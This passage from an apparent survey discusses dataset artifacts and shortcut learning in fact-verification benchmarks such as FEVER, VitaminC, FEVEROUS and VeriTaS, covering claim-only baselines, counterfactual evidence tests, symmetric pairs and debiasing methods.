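Some patterns that baselines exploit are true of the world. False claims are common among those that journalists check, and a tool that sorts their incoming claims would be worse if it ignored this. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue similarly that readers rely on default assumptions to understand language, such as that people are happy to receive gifts, and that removing every such regularity from a dataset would keep models from learning them.

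The argument from baselines still applies when a regularity is true of real claims, because a predictor that uses only that regularity ignores the evidence. How much this matters depends on what the tool is for. Suppose the evidence favours "supported" by 3 to 1, and 90% of incoming claims are false. The odds that the claim is true are then 3 × 0.1 / 0.9, or 1 to 3, so the most accurate answer is "refuted". That answer is right three times out of four, which makes it useful for deciding which claims to check first. It is hard to defend as a published verdict, because the evidence printed next to it supports the claim.

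### When every word counts as a cue

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a much stricter standard. They define a competency problem as one in which no single feature, such as the presence of a word, gives any information about the label. With two labels, p(label | word) must be 0.5 for every word. They argue that language understanding is a competency problem, since even "amazing" can appear in a negative review, after a negation or in sarcasm. They therefore count every correlation between a single word and a label as an artifact.

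They model the writers' bias as throwing examples away. If a writer rejects a share r of the examples in which a word occurs with one of two labels, the word's share of the other label rises from 0.5 to 1 / (2 − r). With r = 0.18, it is 0.55. To detect such a shift, they use a standard test:

z = (observed share − expected share) / √(expected share × (1 − expected share) / n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs. For a word with a share of 0.55, z is 1 after 100 occurrences and 10 after 10,000. The cutoff for SNLI's 28,000 words corresponds to a z of about 5, so the same small bias counts as an artifact only if the dataset is large enough. SNLI's strongest artifacts for the neutral label are "for" and "to". Trained models do pick up such slight biases. Given only a single word, an ALBERT model trained on SNLI assigned the associated label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points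 higher for the words with the highest z than for those with the lowest.

One objection to this standard is that almost every dataset fails it. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) illustrates this with a toy grammar for restaurant reviews. For no part of a sentence to predict the label, exactly half of the positive reviews and exactly half of the negative reviews must be negated sentences, and the food must be unrelated to the opinion. A larger grammar would need more of these coincidences.

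He also points out that the correlations differ in kind. Suppose "pizza" and "amazing" both predict positive reviews, but "pizza" does so only because reviewers like pizza. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves a review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. The first correlation is likely to cause errors on new data, while the second comes from the word's meaning. The counts look the same for both, so telling them apart requires knowledge of the task.

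The claim-only baseline mostly avoids this objection because it measures how much such correlations improve accuracy, not whether they exist. A word with a share of 0.55 adds 5 points on the claims that contain it. FEVER's "did not", which occurs mostly in refuted claims, adds far more. Demanding perfect balance would also be self-defeating if it extended to combinations of features, because, as Schwartz and Stanovsky note, balancing every combination leaves nothing to learn. In fact verification, the correct rule is itself a combination of claim and evidence.

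### Measuring the distance from the floor

To see what a system adds to a baseline, divide its gain by the largest gain that was possible:

share of headroom gained = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

The floor is the score of the best baseline. Weather forecasters use the same kind of ratio, called a skill score, and Cohen's kappa has the same form with chance agreement as the floor. The figures below are invented:

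| Dataset | Floor | System's accuracy | Share of headroom gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three equal labels | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 62% of claims refuted | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| The same, with a claim-only model at 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.29 |

An accuracy of 0.60 on the first dataset would gain 40% of the headroom, more than an accuracy of 0.80 gains in the last row. On FEVER, Thorne and Vlachos's model with evidence gained about 71% of the headroom above their claim-only model. Feng and colleagues calculated the 15% they report in the same way, with the hypothesis-only model as the floor.

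The ratio does not count the claims that a system checks. In the last row, the system correctly labels at least 8 claims in 100 that the claim-only model gets wrong. The scores don't show how it reached its other 72 correct labels. The formula also assumes that a perfect score is possible. If label errors cap the score at 0.90, the ratio in the second row rises from 0.47 to 0.64.

Systems that gain the same headroom can still differ in which claims they get right. Suppose 70 of 100 claims are refuted and 30 supported:

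| System (invented) | Supported claims labelled correctly | Refuted claims labelled correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12 of 30 | 68 of 70 | 0.80 |
| Y | 24 of 30 | 56 of 70 | 0.80 |

Systems X and Y both close a third of the gap between the accuracy of always answering "refuted" and perfect accuracy. But X answers "refuted" to 86 of the 100 claims, so it has mostly learned how common each label is, while Y is equally accurate on both labels. Comparing results across groups of claims can also show whether a system relies on a single cue. If a system treats negation as a sign that a claim is refuted, its recall should be especially low on supported claims that contain "not".

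On a small test set, a gain may be due to chance. The 95% margin of error for an accuracy p on n claims is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n), which is 8 points at 0.80 on 100 claims. *Identity or Evidence?* (Brilli and Georgila, 2026) reports that a language model scored 0.531 on 286 questions about drug development when it couldn't see the names involved. The 95% interval, 0.474 to 0.589, includes the 0.521 scored by always giving the more common answer. The score is therefore consistent with no skill, but also with a real advantage of 6 points.

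A system and its baseline label the same claims, so their scores differ only because of claims that exactly one of them gets right. Suppose the system leads by 6 points on 300 claims. If it alone is right on 40 claims and the baseline alone on 22, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If the counts are 90 and 72, the same 6-point lead would arise by chance about 18% of the time. McNemar's test calculates these probabilities, and Brilli and Georgila use it for all their paired comparisons.

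### Changing a cue and watching the verdict

Researchers test whether a model uses a cue by changing only the cue and checking whether the verdict changes. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this for textual entailment. A language model writes small programs that detect possible cues, such as a negation in the hypothesis, and a statistical test keeps the cues that predict a label. Another language model then edits the cue out of each example without changing the correct label. If the trained model's probability for the associated label falls, the model was using the cue.

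They tested ten cues from MNLI this way. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six. Neither used the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it raises the odds of its label tenfold. In two sets of film reviews, BERT relied on none of the 13 word cues they could test, so neither model-independent statistics nor high precision showed that the model used a cue. The method finds only cues that a short program can detect, and an edit that removes a cue may change other things as well. In a manual check, 94 of 100 edits kept the correct label.

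Whether a model's verdict should change when a cue is removed depends on the cue. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) separates irrelevant cues, such as a director's name in a film review, from necessary ones, such as "not". Removing "not" from a claim usually reverses its meaning, so a model is right to change its verdict. To test for overreliance on a necessary cue, researchers have to keep it and change the words around it, and the result then depends on what they change. For example, RoBERTa was right on 93.6% of MNLI's own non-entailment pairs with high word overlap, but on only 56.2% of such pairs in HANS, a test set that uses grammatical constructions rare in MNLI.

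Many fact-checking systems attach a label such as "high trust" or "low trust" to each source. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) swapped these labels on 1,584 claims, 984 of them from AVeriTeC, and left the evidence text unchanged. In their view, the labels should affect the model's confidence and its decision to search further, but not its verdict. The swap did affect confidence and searching as intended. But among the cases where the model was confident before or after the swap, the verdict also changed in 4% to 23% for the Qwen3 models and in up to 50% for Veri-R1, a model trained for fact-checking.

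Most of these changes were to or from NEI, which is a reasonable reaction to learning that every source is unreliable. Changes between "supported" and "refuted" are harder to justify, and they made up 13% to 40% of the changes in the main experiment. Some of these could still be sensible. In one of the paper's examples, the model switches to "refuted", the correct label, after the source that contradicts the claim becomes trusted. But for one of the models, 74% of the reversals happened when all the trusted sources became untrusted at once, which gives no reason to prefer the opposite verdict.

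Further training made the problem worse in the larger Qwen3 model. The share of confident verdicts that changed rose from 10.5% to 15.0%, while accuracy fell by only 2 points. Every training claim with a low-trust source was labeled "refuted", so the model could have learned this association from the data, although Su and colleagues did not test this separately.

Researchers can change the evidence instead of a cue, but simply deleting it is a poor test. Brilli and Georgila gave Claude Opus 5 a gene, a disease and a dossier of genetic evidence, and asked whether a drug programme had advanced beyond the second phase of clinical trials:

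| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Names and dossier | 0.783 |
| Dossier with the names hidden | 0.531 |
| Names without the dossier | 0.836 |

The model was more accurate without the dossier, but this doesn't show that it had ignored the dossier's contents, because deleting it also shortened the prompt and changed its format. Dossiers from other cases and dossiers with scrambled numbers also lowered accuracy. To check that the model could use evidence at all, the researchers added a line that gave the right answer 95% of the time, and accuracy rose to 0.962.

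A second experiment used questions about scientific papers and removed words from the supporting passage in steps. Hiding the names made no difference when the model had the full passage, but lowered the score by 13.5 points when the whole passage was removed. A model may therefore rely on a shortcut only when the evidence is not enough to answer the question.

A cleaner alternative to deletion is to keep the claim and replace its evidence with a text that leads to a different verdict, as *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) does with FEVER claims. Any change in the verdict must then come from the evidence. But one kind of change is not enough to identify what a model reads:

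| Predictor | Evidence changed so that the label changes | Claim changed so that the label changes | Irrelevant cue changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares claim and evidence | verdict changes | verdict changes | verdict stays |
| Reads only the claim | verdict stays | verdict changes | verdict stays |
| Reads only the evidence | verdict changes | verdict stays | verdict stays |
| Gives every claim the same label | verdict stays | verdict stays | verdict stays |

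Changing only the evidence can't distinguish a model that reads only the claim from one that always gives the same answer, and changing only an irrelevant cue can't distinguish any of the four from one another. *PragMatch* (2026), which tests whether models recognize sarcasm in images with captions, ran into the second problem. Two models answered "not sarcastic" almost every time, so misleading cues hardly changed their answers and the models looked robust.

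In *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for models that report a quantity. If the output depends on a fixed power of each of n inputs, a tester needs at least n independent changes to work out which inputs the model uses, and making one change larger does not make up for a missing one. They tested models that estimate the speed of a falling droplet from a video with a ruler in the frame. Relabelling the ruler so that each mark stands for twice the length should double the reported speed. If the speed stays the same, the model may be ignoring the ruler or giving the same answer to every video. They could not distinguish any of the three models they tested from the same model instructed to ignore the video.

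Their paper also gives the floor for such tests. A model that ignores the input can do no better than a constant guess, which is right a third of the time if the test has three equally common versions that call for different answers. With 243 answers, a model would need a true success rate of at least 41% for a tester to have an 80% chance of showing that it beats this floor. Because those answers came from only 27 clips, the required rate rises to about 47% to 51%.

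Changing both the claim and the evidence won't expose every joint shortcut. Elazar and colleagues warn that a model relying on word overlap can pass their test almost perfectly, because a random replacement text shares few words with the text it is paired with. Much of SURE-RAG's evidence-swap test has the same low overlap. Detecting such a model requires replacement evidence that shares as many words with the claim as the original did but leads to a different verdict.

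## Dataset designs that weaken shortcuts

Dataset makers can include such replacement evidence in the dataset. Most other ways to weaken shortcuts lower the scores of one or two baselines but barely change the others.

### Equal label shares

If every label has an equal share of the claims, a program can't gain accuracy by always guessing the most common label. With two labels, a program that ignores its input is right half the time. Equal shares don't stop a model from using the wording of the claims as a shortcut, however. FEVER's development set has equal shares, and the claim-only BERT still labelled 61.7% of its claims correctly.

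Real claims are hard to balance by label because fact-checkers rarely confirm the claims they check. In VeriTaS, a benchmark that adds newly fact-checked claims every quarter, Rothermel and colleagues call a claim "intact" if its text is true, its pictures belong to the event it describes and it omits no essential context. Only about 0.3% of the fact-checks they processed gave an intact claim, but each quarter's set has 500 intact claims and 500 "compromised" ones.

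The benchmark rates claims from −1 (compromised) to 1 (intact) and ranks systems by mean squared error (MSE), the average squared distance between the predicted and the correct rating. Suppose a share p of the claims are intact and every correct rating is exactly 1 or −1. The best constant guess is then the average rating, 2p − 1, and its error is

MSE = 1 − (2p − 1)² = 4p(1 − p)

A program that gives every claim the same rating would have an error of 1 if half the claims were intact, but only 0.012 if 0.3% were. Rothermel and colleagues already consider 0.04 very good, so without balancing, such a program would look almost perfect.

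Balancing also exposes systems that lean towards "false". On the claims from early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro without web search had an MSE of 0.049 on compromised claims and 1.210 on intact ones. Rating every intact claim 0 ("don't know") would have given a lower error. Its overall MSE was 0.636 on the balanced set, but would have been about 0.05 on a set with the natural shares of compromised and intact claims.

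However, a score on a balanced set doesn't measure how well a system would do on the claims that reach a newsroom. Suppose a system correctly classifies 90% of intact claims and 90% of compromised ones. On a balanced set, 90% of the claims it labels intact are intact. Among 1,000 claims in the natural proportions, it would correctly label about 3 as intact and wrongly label about 100 as intact, so fewer than 3% of its "intact" verdicts would be right. Rothermel and colleagues publish the natural proportions next to the balanced set, so readers can make this correction.

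Balancing can also create a new shortcut when the added true claims are generated. To balance VeriTaS, Rothermel and colleagues had language models rewrite about 32,000 compromised claims to make them true, using the fact-checkers' explanations. They dropped 23% of the rewrites because a model judged that people would not plausibly share them. Almost all of the intact claims in VeriTaS are rewrites, so a system that recognized rewrites could predict the verdict without checking the claim.

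To test for this, they compared two models on rewritten claims and on the 147 intact claims that had not needed rewriting:

| | Intact, original (147) | Intact, rewritten (300) | Compromised (300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, accuracy | 71.4% | 66.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.2, MSE | 0.577 | 0.460 | 0.189 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy | 88.4% | 83.7% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MSE | 0.264 | 0.270 | 0.349 |

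If the models could recognize the rewrites by their style, both should do better on them than on the originals. Only GPT-5.2 did, and only on MSE. This is weak evidence against a shortcut, though, because neither model had trained on VeriTaS and so could not have learned the style of its rewrites. Khatiwada found the punctuation cue in the Nepali caption dataset NepOOC-M by training a classifier on labelled examples. Rothermel and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning might reveal a shortcut and leave that test for later. A simple version would be to train a claim-only model on the older quarters and test it on the newest.

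### Symmetric pairs

A stronger design makes every claim appear under both labels. In 2019, Schuster and colleagues did this with 239 claim-evidence pairs from FEVER, 99 supported and 140 refuted. For each pair, they wrote a new claim and a new evidence sentence that stated a contrary fact but stood in the same relation to each other. For example, FEVER pairs the claim that Tim Roth is an English actor with evidence that he is one. The new claim and evidence both describe him as American, so the new pair is also supported. Swapping the evidence between these two pairs gives two more, both refuted because the claim and evidence now give different nationalities. This expanded the 239 pairs to 956.

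In the full set, the claim alone does not predict the label, because each of the 478 claims occurs in two pairs with opposite labels. A predictor that uses only the claim must give both pairs the same verdict, so it gets one of them right, or neither if it answers NEI, which is never correct here. Its accuracy over the 956 pairs is therefore exactly 50% if it never answers NEI and lower otherwise, whether it relies on telltale phrases, the topic or remembered facts. For the same reason, any phrase in the claims occurs equally often under each label. The same argument holds for the evidence, since each evidence sentence also occurs in two pairs with opposite labels.

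Models trained on FEVER, including ESIM, an older neural network that matches words between two texts, did much worse on the new pairs than on FEVER's own supported and refuted claims.

| Model | FEVER development set | Generated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% |

The 50% of a coin toss may be the wrong comparison for these scores. The proof of the 50% figure needs all four pairs of each group, and the generated pairs seem to be only the three new ones. A predictor that reads only the claim and labelled the original pair correctly would get one of those three right. It is wrong when the original claim is paired with the new evidence, and right on one of the two pairs with the new claim. Schuster and colleagues chose only original pairs that NSMN had labelled correctly, so NSMN would have scored about 33% if it had ignored the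 evidence. Its 58.7% therefore shows that the evidence did affect its verdicts. With the original pairs included, its accuracy would be about 69%.

Symmetric pairs can still contain cues that depend on both texts. The table gives the share of the claim's words that also occur in the evidence, for two groups that Schuster and colleagues print:

| Claim | Evidence | Label | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
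| Tim Roth is an English actor | says English | supported | 5 of 6 |
| Tim Roth is an American actor | says American | supported | 5 of 6 |
| Tim Roth is an English actor | says American | refuted | 4 of 6 |
| Tim Roth is an American actor | says English | refuted | 4 of 6 |
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers | says he played only for the Giants | supported | 2 of 8 |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers | says he played for the Lakers | supported | 4 of 6 |
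| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers | says he played for the Lakers | refuted | 3 of 8 |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers | says he played only for the Giants | refuted | 3 of 6 |

A program that answers "supported" whenever the overlap is above 0.75 gets all four Tim Roth pairs right without using the meaning of the words. The writer swapped one word in both texts, so that word matches only in the supported pairs. No threshold works for the Magic Johnson pairs, because the two supported pairs have the highest and the lowest overlap of the four. His claims differ by a negation, and the negated claim shares more words with the sentence that refutes it than with the one that supports it.

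The paper prints two more groups. The rule works for the one about Telemundo, where the writer swapped "English-language" and "Spanish-language". It fails for the one about Aristotle's visit to Athens, where each claim has the same overlap with both evidence sentences. With the threshold at 0.75, the rule gets 12 of the 16 printed pairs right. The four printed groups are not a random sample, but they show that a symmetric dataset should still be tested with an overlap baseline.

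Schuster and colleagues considered a symmetric training set too expensive to write, so they made only a test set. They left out NEI pairs because these are easy to generate, but the experiments on NEI evidence show that the easily generated pairs are the ones with shortcuts. Two people checked 285 of the test set's pairs and agreed with the labels 94% of the time.

### Contrastive evidence from Wikipedia's edits

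Two years later, Schuster and colleagues built the dataset VitaminC from Wikipedia's revision history, which supplied contrary evidence with less work. Wikipedia's editors constantly change facts, and each such edit leaves two nearly identical sentences that disagree. From about 200 million revisions, a classifier picked out some 305,000 edited sentences that looked like changes of fact, and annotators confirmed 107,056 of them. For each one, a writer produced one claim that only the old sentence supports and another that only the new sentence supports. This gave 325,724 pairs of claim and evidence. Another 163,180 came from editing FEVER evidence in the same way as for the symmetric test set.

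One edit shows how the instruction not to copy from the evidence limits word overlap. The edit raises the number of Prius cars sold from 4.7 million to 5.264 million and lowers their share of the maker's worldwide sales from 66.8% to 65.4%. One claim puts the sales at less than 5 million and the share at over 65.5%, which the old sentence supports and the new one refutes. The same eight of the claim's 14 words occur in both sentences, so a system cannot use overlap to separate the supported pair from the refuted one and has to compare the numbers.

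Some claims still copy their evidence. Another edit changes the description of the boxer Diego Corrales's parents, and the claim repeats the new description, so it shares more words with the sentence that supports it. Over the whole dataset, supported pairs have slightly more overlap than refuted ones, about as in FEVER. The NEI pairs are a clearer improvement, with more overlap than FEVER's because their evidence comes from the same edits. Schuster and colleagues compare the distributions of overlap, which doesn't show how well an overlap-only baseline would score.

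A claim-only model scored 50% on the part of the dataset based on real edits, the same as always answering "supported". This is expected because each claim occurs once with a sentence that supports it and once with one that does not, so a claim-only model can be right about only one of the two. An evidence-only model may do slightly better. When an edit only added a fact, the writer produced a single claim, which the longer sentence supports and the shorter one neither supports nor refutes. The model could learn to associate longer sentences with "supported" in these cases.

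Training on VitaminC made models respond more to the evidence. The table shows results for a small ALBERT model. The adversarial claims come from a competition whose entrants tried to fool FEVER-trained systems. The last column is the share of FEVER claims whose verdict changed when the researchers substituted contrary evidence.

| Training data | FEVER | VitaminC, real edits | Adversarial claims | Symmetric pairs | Verdict changed with the evidence |
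|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 95.1% | 54.8% | 62.0% | 81.2% | 55.5% |
| VitaminC | 74.6% | 86.2% | 71.4% | 90.2% | 84.1% |
| Both | 94.2% | 86.3% | 68.8% | 91.6% | 85.9% |

On real edits, the FEVER-trained model was barely better than always answering "supported", which would be right about 50% of the time. Adding VitaminC to the training data lowered its score on FEVER by less than a point. The gain on symmetric pairs comes partly from training on similar examples, since a third of VitaminC is constructed the same way. The 7-point gain on adversarial claims is better evidence, because other people wrote those claims for another purpose. More training data alone does not explain the gains. When Schuster and colleagues kept the training set at 100,000 pairs and replaced FEVER pairs with VitaminC pairs, accuracy on the adversarial and symmetric sets kept rising.

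VitaminC's coverage reflects what editors change. In a sample of 100 claims based on real edits, 48 were about quantities. About 15% of all claims based on real edits concern COVID-19. The pairs based on FEVER add more claims about people and places, whose basic facts rarely change.

### Checks while the annotators are still writing

The makers of *FEVEROUS* let annotators write fairly freely and measured correlations throughout the annotation. Their measure, normalized pointwise mutual information, compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

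nPMI(x, y) = log( p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ) / −log p(x, y)

It is 0 for unrelated things and 1 for things that only occur together. No word in the claims had a strong association with a verdict, but several other associations remained:

| Feature | Associated with | nPMI |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is an altered version of an earlier claim | refuted | 0.23 |
| Claim combines the given passage with other information | supported | 0.17 |
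| Evidence is the first item on its page | supported | 0.14 |
| Evidence comes after the twentieth item on its page | NEI | 0.09 |

These values are easy to underestimate. Suppose the evidence is the first item on the page for 20% of claims (an invented figure). An nPMI of 0.14 would then mean that 73% of those claims are supported, compared with 56% of all claims. A system that searches Wikipedia can often recognize an opening sentence or the summary box at the top of a page, so it could use this cue without reading the claim.

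The makers consider the first two rows less important because they did not release the type of each claim. A system could still guess some types from the wording, as "which" and "who" are slightly more common in claims that combine information (nPMI 0.07). The effect on accuracy seems small, since the claim-only model scored 0.58 against 0.56 for the constant guess. That is about 5% of the possible improvement, compared with 43% for the claim-only BERT on FEVER.

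That comparison makes FEVEROUS look a little better than it should. Only 5% of its claims are NEI and 56% are supported, so a model could learn a lot about the rarer labels and hardly improve its accuracy. Macro-F1 or the recall for each label would show whether it had. In the test set, 43% of claims are supported and 19% are NEI, so always predicting "supported" would give an accuracy of 0.43 there, not 0.56.

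Several design choices probably helped keep the wording of FEVEROUS claims neutral. Annotators strongly tended to write supported claims, so the interface told them whether their first claim should be true or false, with equal probability. The claims average 25 words and punctuation marks, compared with 9 in FEVER, and only 30% of the altered claims, or a tenth of all claims, were meant to be negations. A claim can therefore be false in some detail without containing a telltale phrase.

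### Rules against easy negations

Rules about wording help less if they are only warnings. FEVER's interface highlighted the word "not", but the cue still appeared in phrases such as "failed to".

*DialFact* (2021), a dataset for checking statements made in conversations, has equal numbers of supported and refuted claims. Software warned workers when they copied an evidence sentence as their claim, wrote too little or selected no evidence. None of these alerts dealt with negation, and "does not", "did not", "are not" and "only one" predicted labels better in the human-written claims than in the machine-generated ones. "Only one" went with a single label 95% of the time. The paper reports no obvious bias because the most typical phrases for the different labels overlap, but lists that mostly overlap can still contain a few strong cues.

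*Fact or Fiction* (2020) introduced SciFact, whose annotators wrote claims from sentences that cite a scientific article, without seeing the article's abstract. An expert in language processing then wrote the negations, avoiding obvious words such as "not". The paper reports that a claim-only model did poorly.

In a later comparison by Usmanova and colleagues, the best claim-only model still scored about 11 points of macro-F1 above random labels on SciFact, though the gap on ClimateCheck was 28. The two datasets differ in topic and in who wrote the claims, so the rule about negations explains at most part of the difference. Careful work by an expert is also hard to scale up, and SciFact has only about 1,400 claims. If one person writes all the negations, their habits can also become a cue.

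### Harder NEI examples

NEI claims need evidence that is related to the claim but does not settle it, because models otherwise learn to predict NEI from placeholders or unrelated sentences. *FEVEROUS* had annotators record such evidence, which produced realistic examples, but only 3% of its training claims are NEI. Given the gold evidence, the baseline classifier had an F1 of 0.05 on NEI, and pretraining it on textual entailment raised this to 0.09. The F1 reached 0.34 only after the researchers added artificial NEI examples to the training set, which they made by deleting a sentence or a table from evidence that contained both.

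The other way is to collect near misses with a search engine and have people check them, though this can leave few examples. Qiu and colleagues started with 250 candidates, of which annotators accepted 223 as truly insufficient and 195 of those as hard. Only 54 ended up in the test set after the researchers had kept related claims out of the training data.

A test set of 54 examples can identify a broken model but is too small to rank two working ones. The model trained on placeholders scored zero, with a 95% confidence interval that reaches only 6.6%, while the interval for the model trained on near misses runs from 59% to 79%. The two annotators usually agreed on whether an example was valid, but they agreed only 55% of the time on what kind of insufficiency it showed.

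Human checking doesn't remove every cue either. Some hard NEI examples are sentences from the same document as the deciding evidence. Simple features such as length separate these almost completely from the other hard examples, even though annotators confirmed both as NEI. Qiu and colleagues therefore ask dataset makers to record how they built each NEI example and to report scores for each kind, including the worst, along with how often a system labels insufficient evidence as supporting or refuting. They recommend at least one easy kind as a control and one hard kind that people have checked, chosen to resemble what the search engine returns in practice.

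### Splits that keep variants together

All these designs produce families of similar examples, which a random split would scatter across the training and test sets. If a true claim is in the training set and an annotator's paraphrase of it is in the test set, a model can reuse the memorized verdict without using the evidence. The duplicate articles in the ISOT corpus caused the same problem.

FEVEROUS uses each Wikipedia page for only one set of three claims and keeps the three in the same split. VitaminC assigns whole articles to a split and follows FEVER's assignment where the two datasets share an article, so a model can be trained on one and tested on the other without having seen the test articles. Qiu and colleagues group examples by the original claim, or by the claim and its document.

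Grouping leaves fewer test examples, 54 in their case. It also only stops a model from using what it remembers about particular claims or articles. If the writers habitually mark false claims with "failed to", the phrase will still appear in every split.

### Repairing the training instead of the data

Researchers who cannot rebuild a dataset can change how a model learns from it. Schuster and colleagues gave more weight to training claims that go against the telltale phrases. Each claim i counts 1 + αᵢ times, where αᵢ is positive, and the bias of phrase j towards label c is

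bias(j, c) = total weight of claims with phrase j and label c / total weight of claims with phrase j

The weights are chosen to minimize the sum, over all phrases, of the largest bias for any label, plus a penalty that keeps the α values small. For example, 83 of every 100 occurrences of "did not" are in refuted claims. To bring that share down to a third, each of the other 17 would have to count almost ten times as much as a refuted one, so a few unusual claims can gain a lot of influence over the model. After reweighting, the actual share was 35%.

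This raised BERT's accuracy on the generated symmetric pairs from 58.3% to 61.6% and lowered it on FEVER from 86.2% to 84.6%. The loss on FEVER may not be real, because Schuster, Shah and colleagues also give averages over five training runs in the paper's code repository, and there accuracy on FEVER did not fall and the gain on the symmetric pairs was slightly larger. In the paper, ESIM lost more accuracy on FEVER than BERT did, 4.8 points, and gained 3.4 points on the symmetric pairs.

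Thorne and Vlachos fine-tuned a FEVER-trained model on symmetric pairs, using a later release that has 708 pairs for development and 712 for testing. Training on the 708 development pairs substantially raised accuracy on the symmetric test pairs, but the model forgot part of what it had learned from FEVER. They reduced the forgetting with elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to the parameters that matter most for the original task. They also tried adding the 708 pairs to the FEVER training set.

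More recent methods don't need a list of telltale phrases. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, first train a very small model and assume that shortcuts fail on the "hard" examples it gets wrong. When the main model trains on an easy example, they mix that example's vector with the vector of a hard example with the same label, which dilutes the shortcut. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, identify the words that most influence a model's prediction, mask them in examples that seem to depend on shortcuts, and penalize the model if its prediction changes.

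| Method, applied to BERT | FEVER, before and after | Symmetric pairs, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, as published | 86.2 → 84.6 | 58.3 → 61.6 |
| Reweighting, average of five runs | 85.9 → 86.0 | 57.5 → 61.6 |
| Further training on 708 symmetric pairs | 86.9 → 78.8 | 74.8 → 87.1 |
| The same with elastic weight consolidation | 86.9 → 82.2 | 74.8 → 85.1 |
| Adding the 708 pairs to FEVER's training set | 86.9 → 86.9 | 74.8 → 79.2 |
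| Mixing easy and hard examples | 88.4 → 87.8 | 55.9 → 68.7 |
| Masking influential words | 85.6 → 86.4 | 55.1 → 59.2 |

Scores are comparable only within a row. Every row uses BERT, but the starting scores on symmetric pairs range from 55% to 75%, partly because the papers use different releases of the test set.

Further training on symmetric pairs gives one of the two largest gains, about 12 points, but also the largest loss. Part of the loss is unrelated to shortcuts. The 708 pairs contain no NEI claims, so the model learns to predict that label less often. Part of the gain may not come from better reading, because the training and test pairs are built the same way. A model could learn from the training pairs that a matching word means "supported", the rule that solves the Tim Roth group. Adding the pairs to FEVER's training set does not lower accuracy on FEVER. This worked better for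 RoBERTa than for BERT, raising RoBERTa's accuracy on symmetric pairs from 78.3% to 87.0%.

Li and colleagues suggest that methods aimed at known shortcuts gain so little because a model that can no longer use one shortcut may use another that nobody has listed. Their own method doesn't depend on such a list, but it gained only 4 points. Korakakis and colleagues gained 13 points, but their model was still 19 points less accurate on symmetric pairs than on FEVER.
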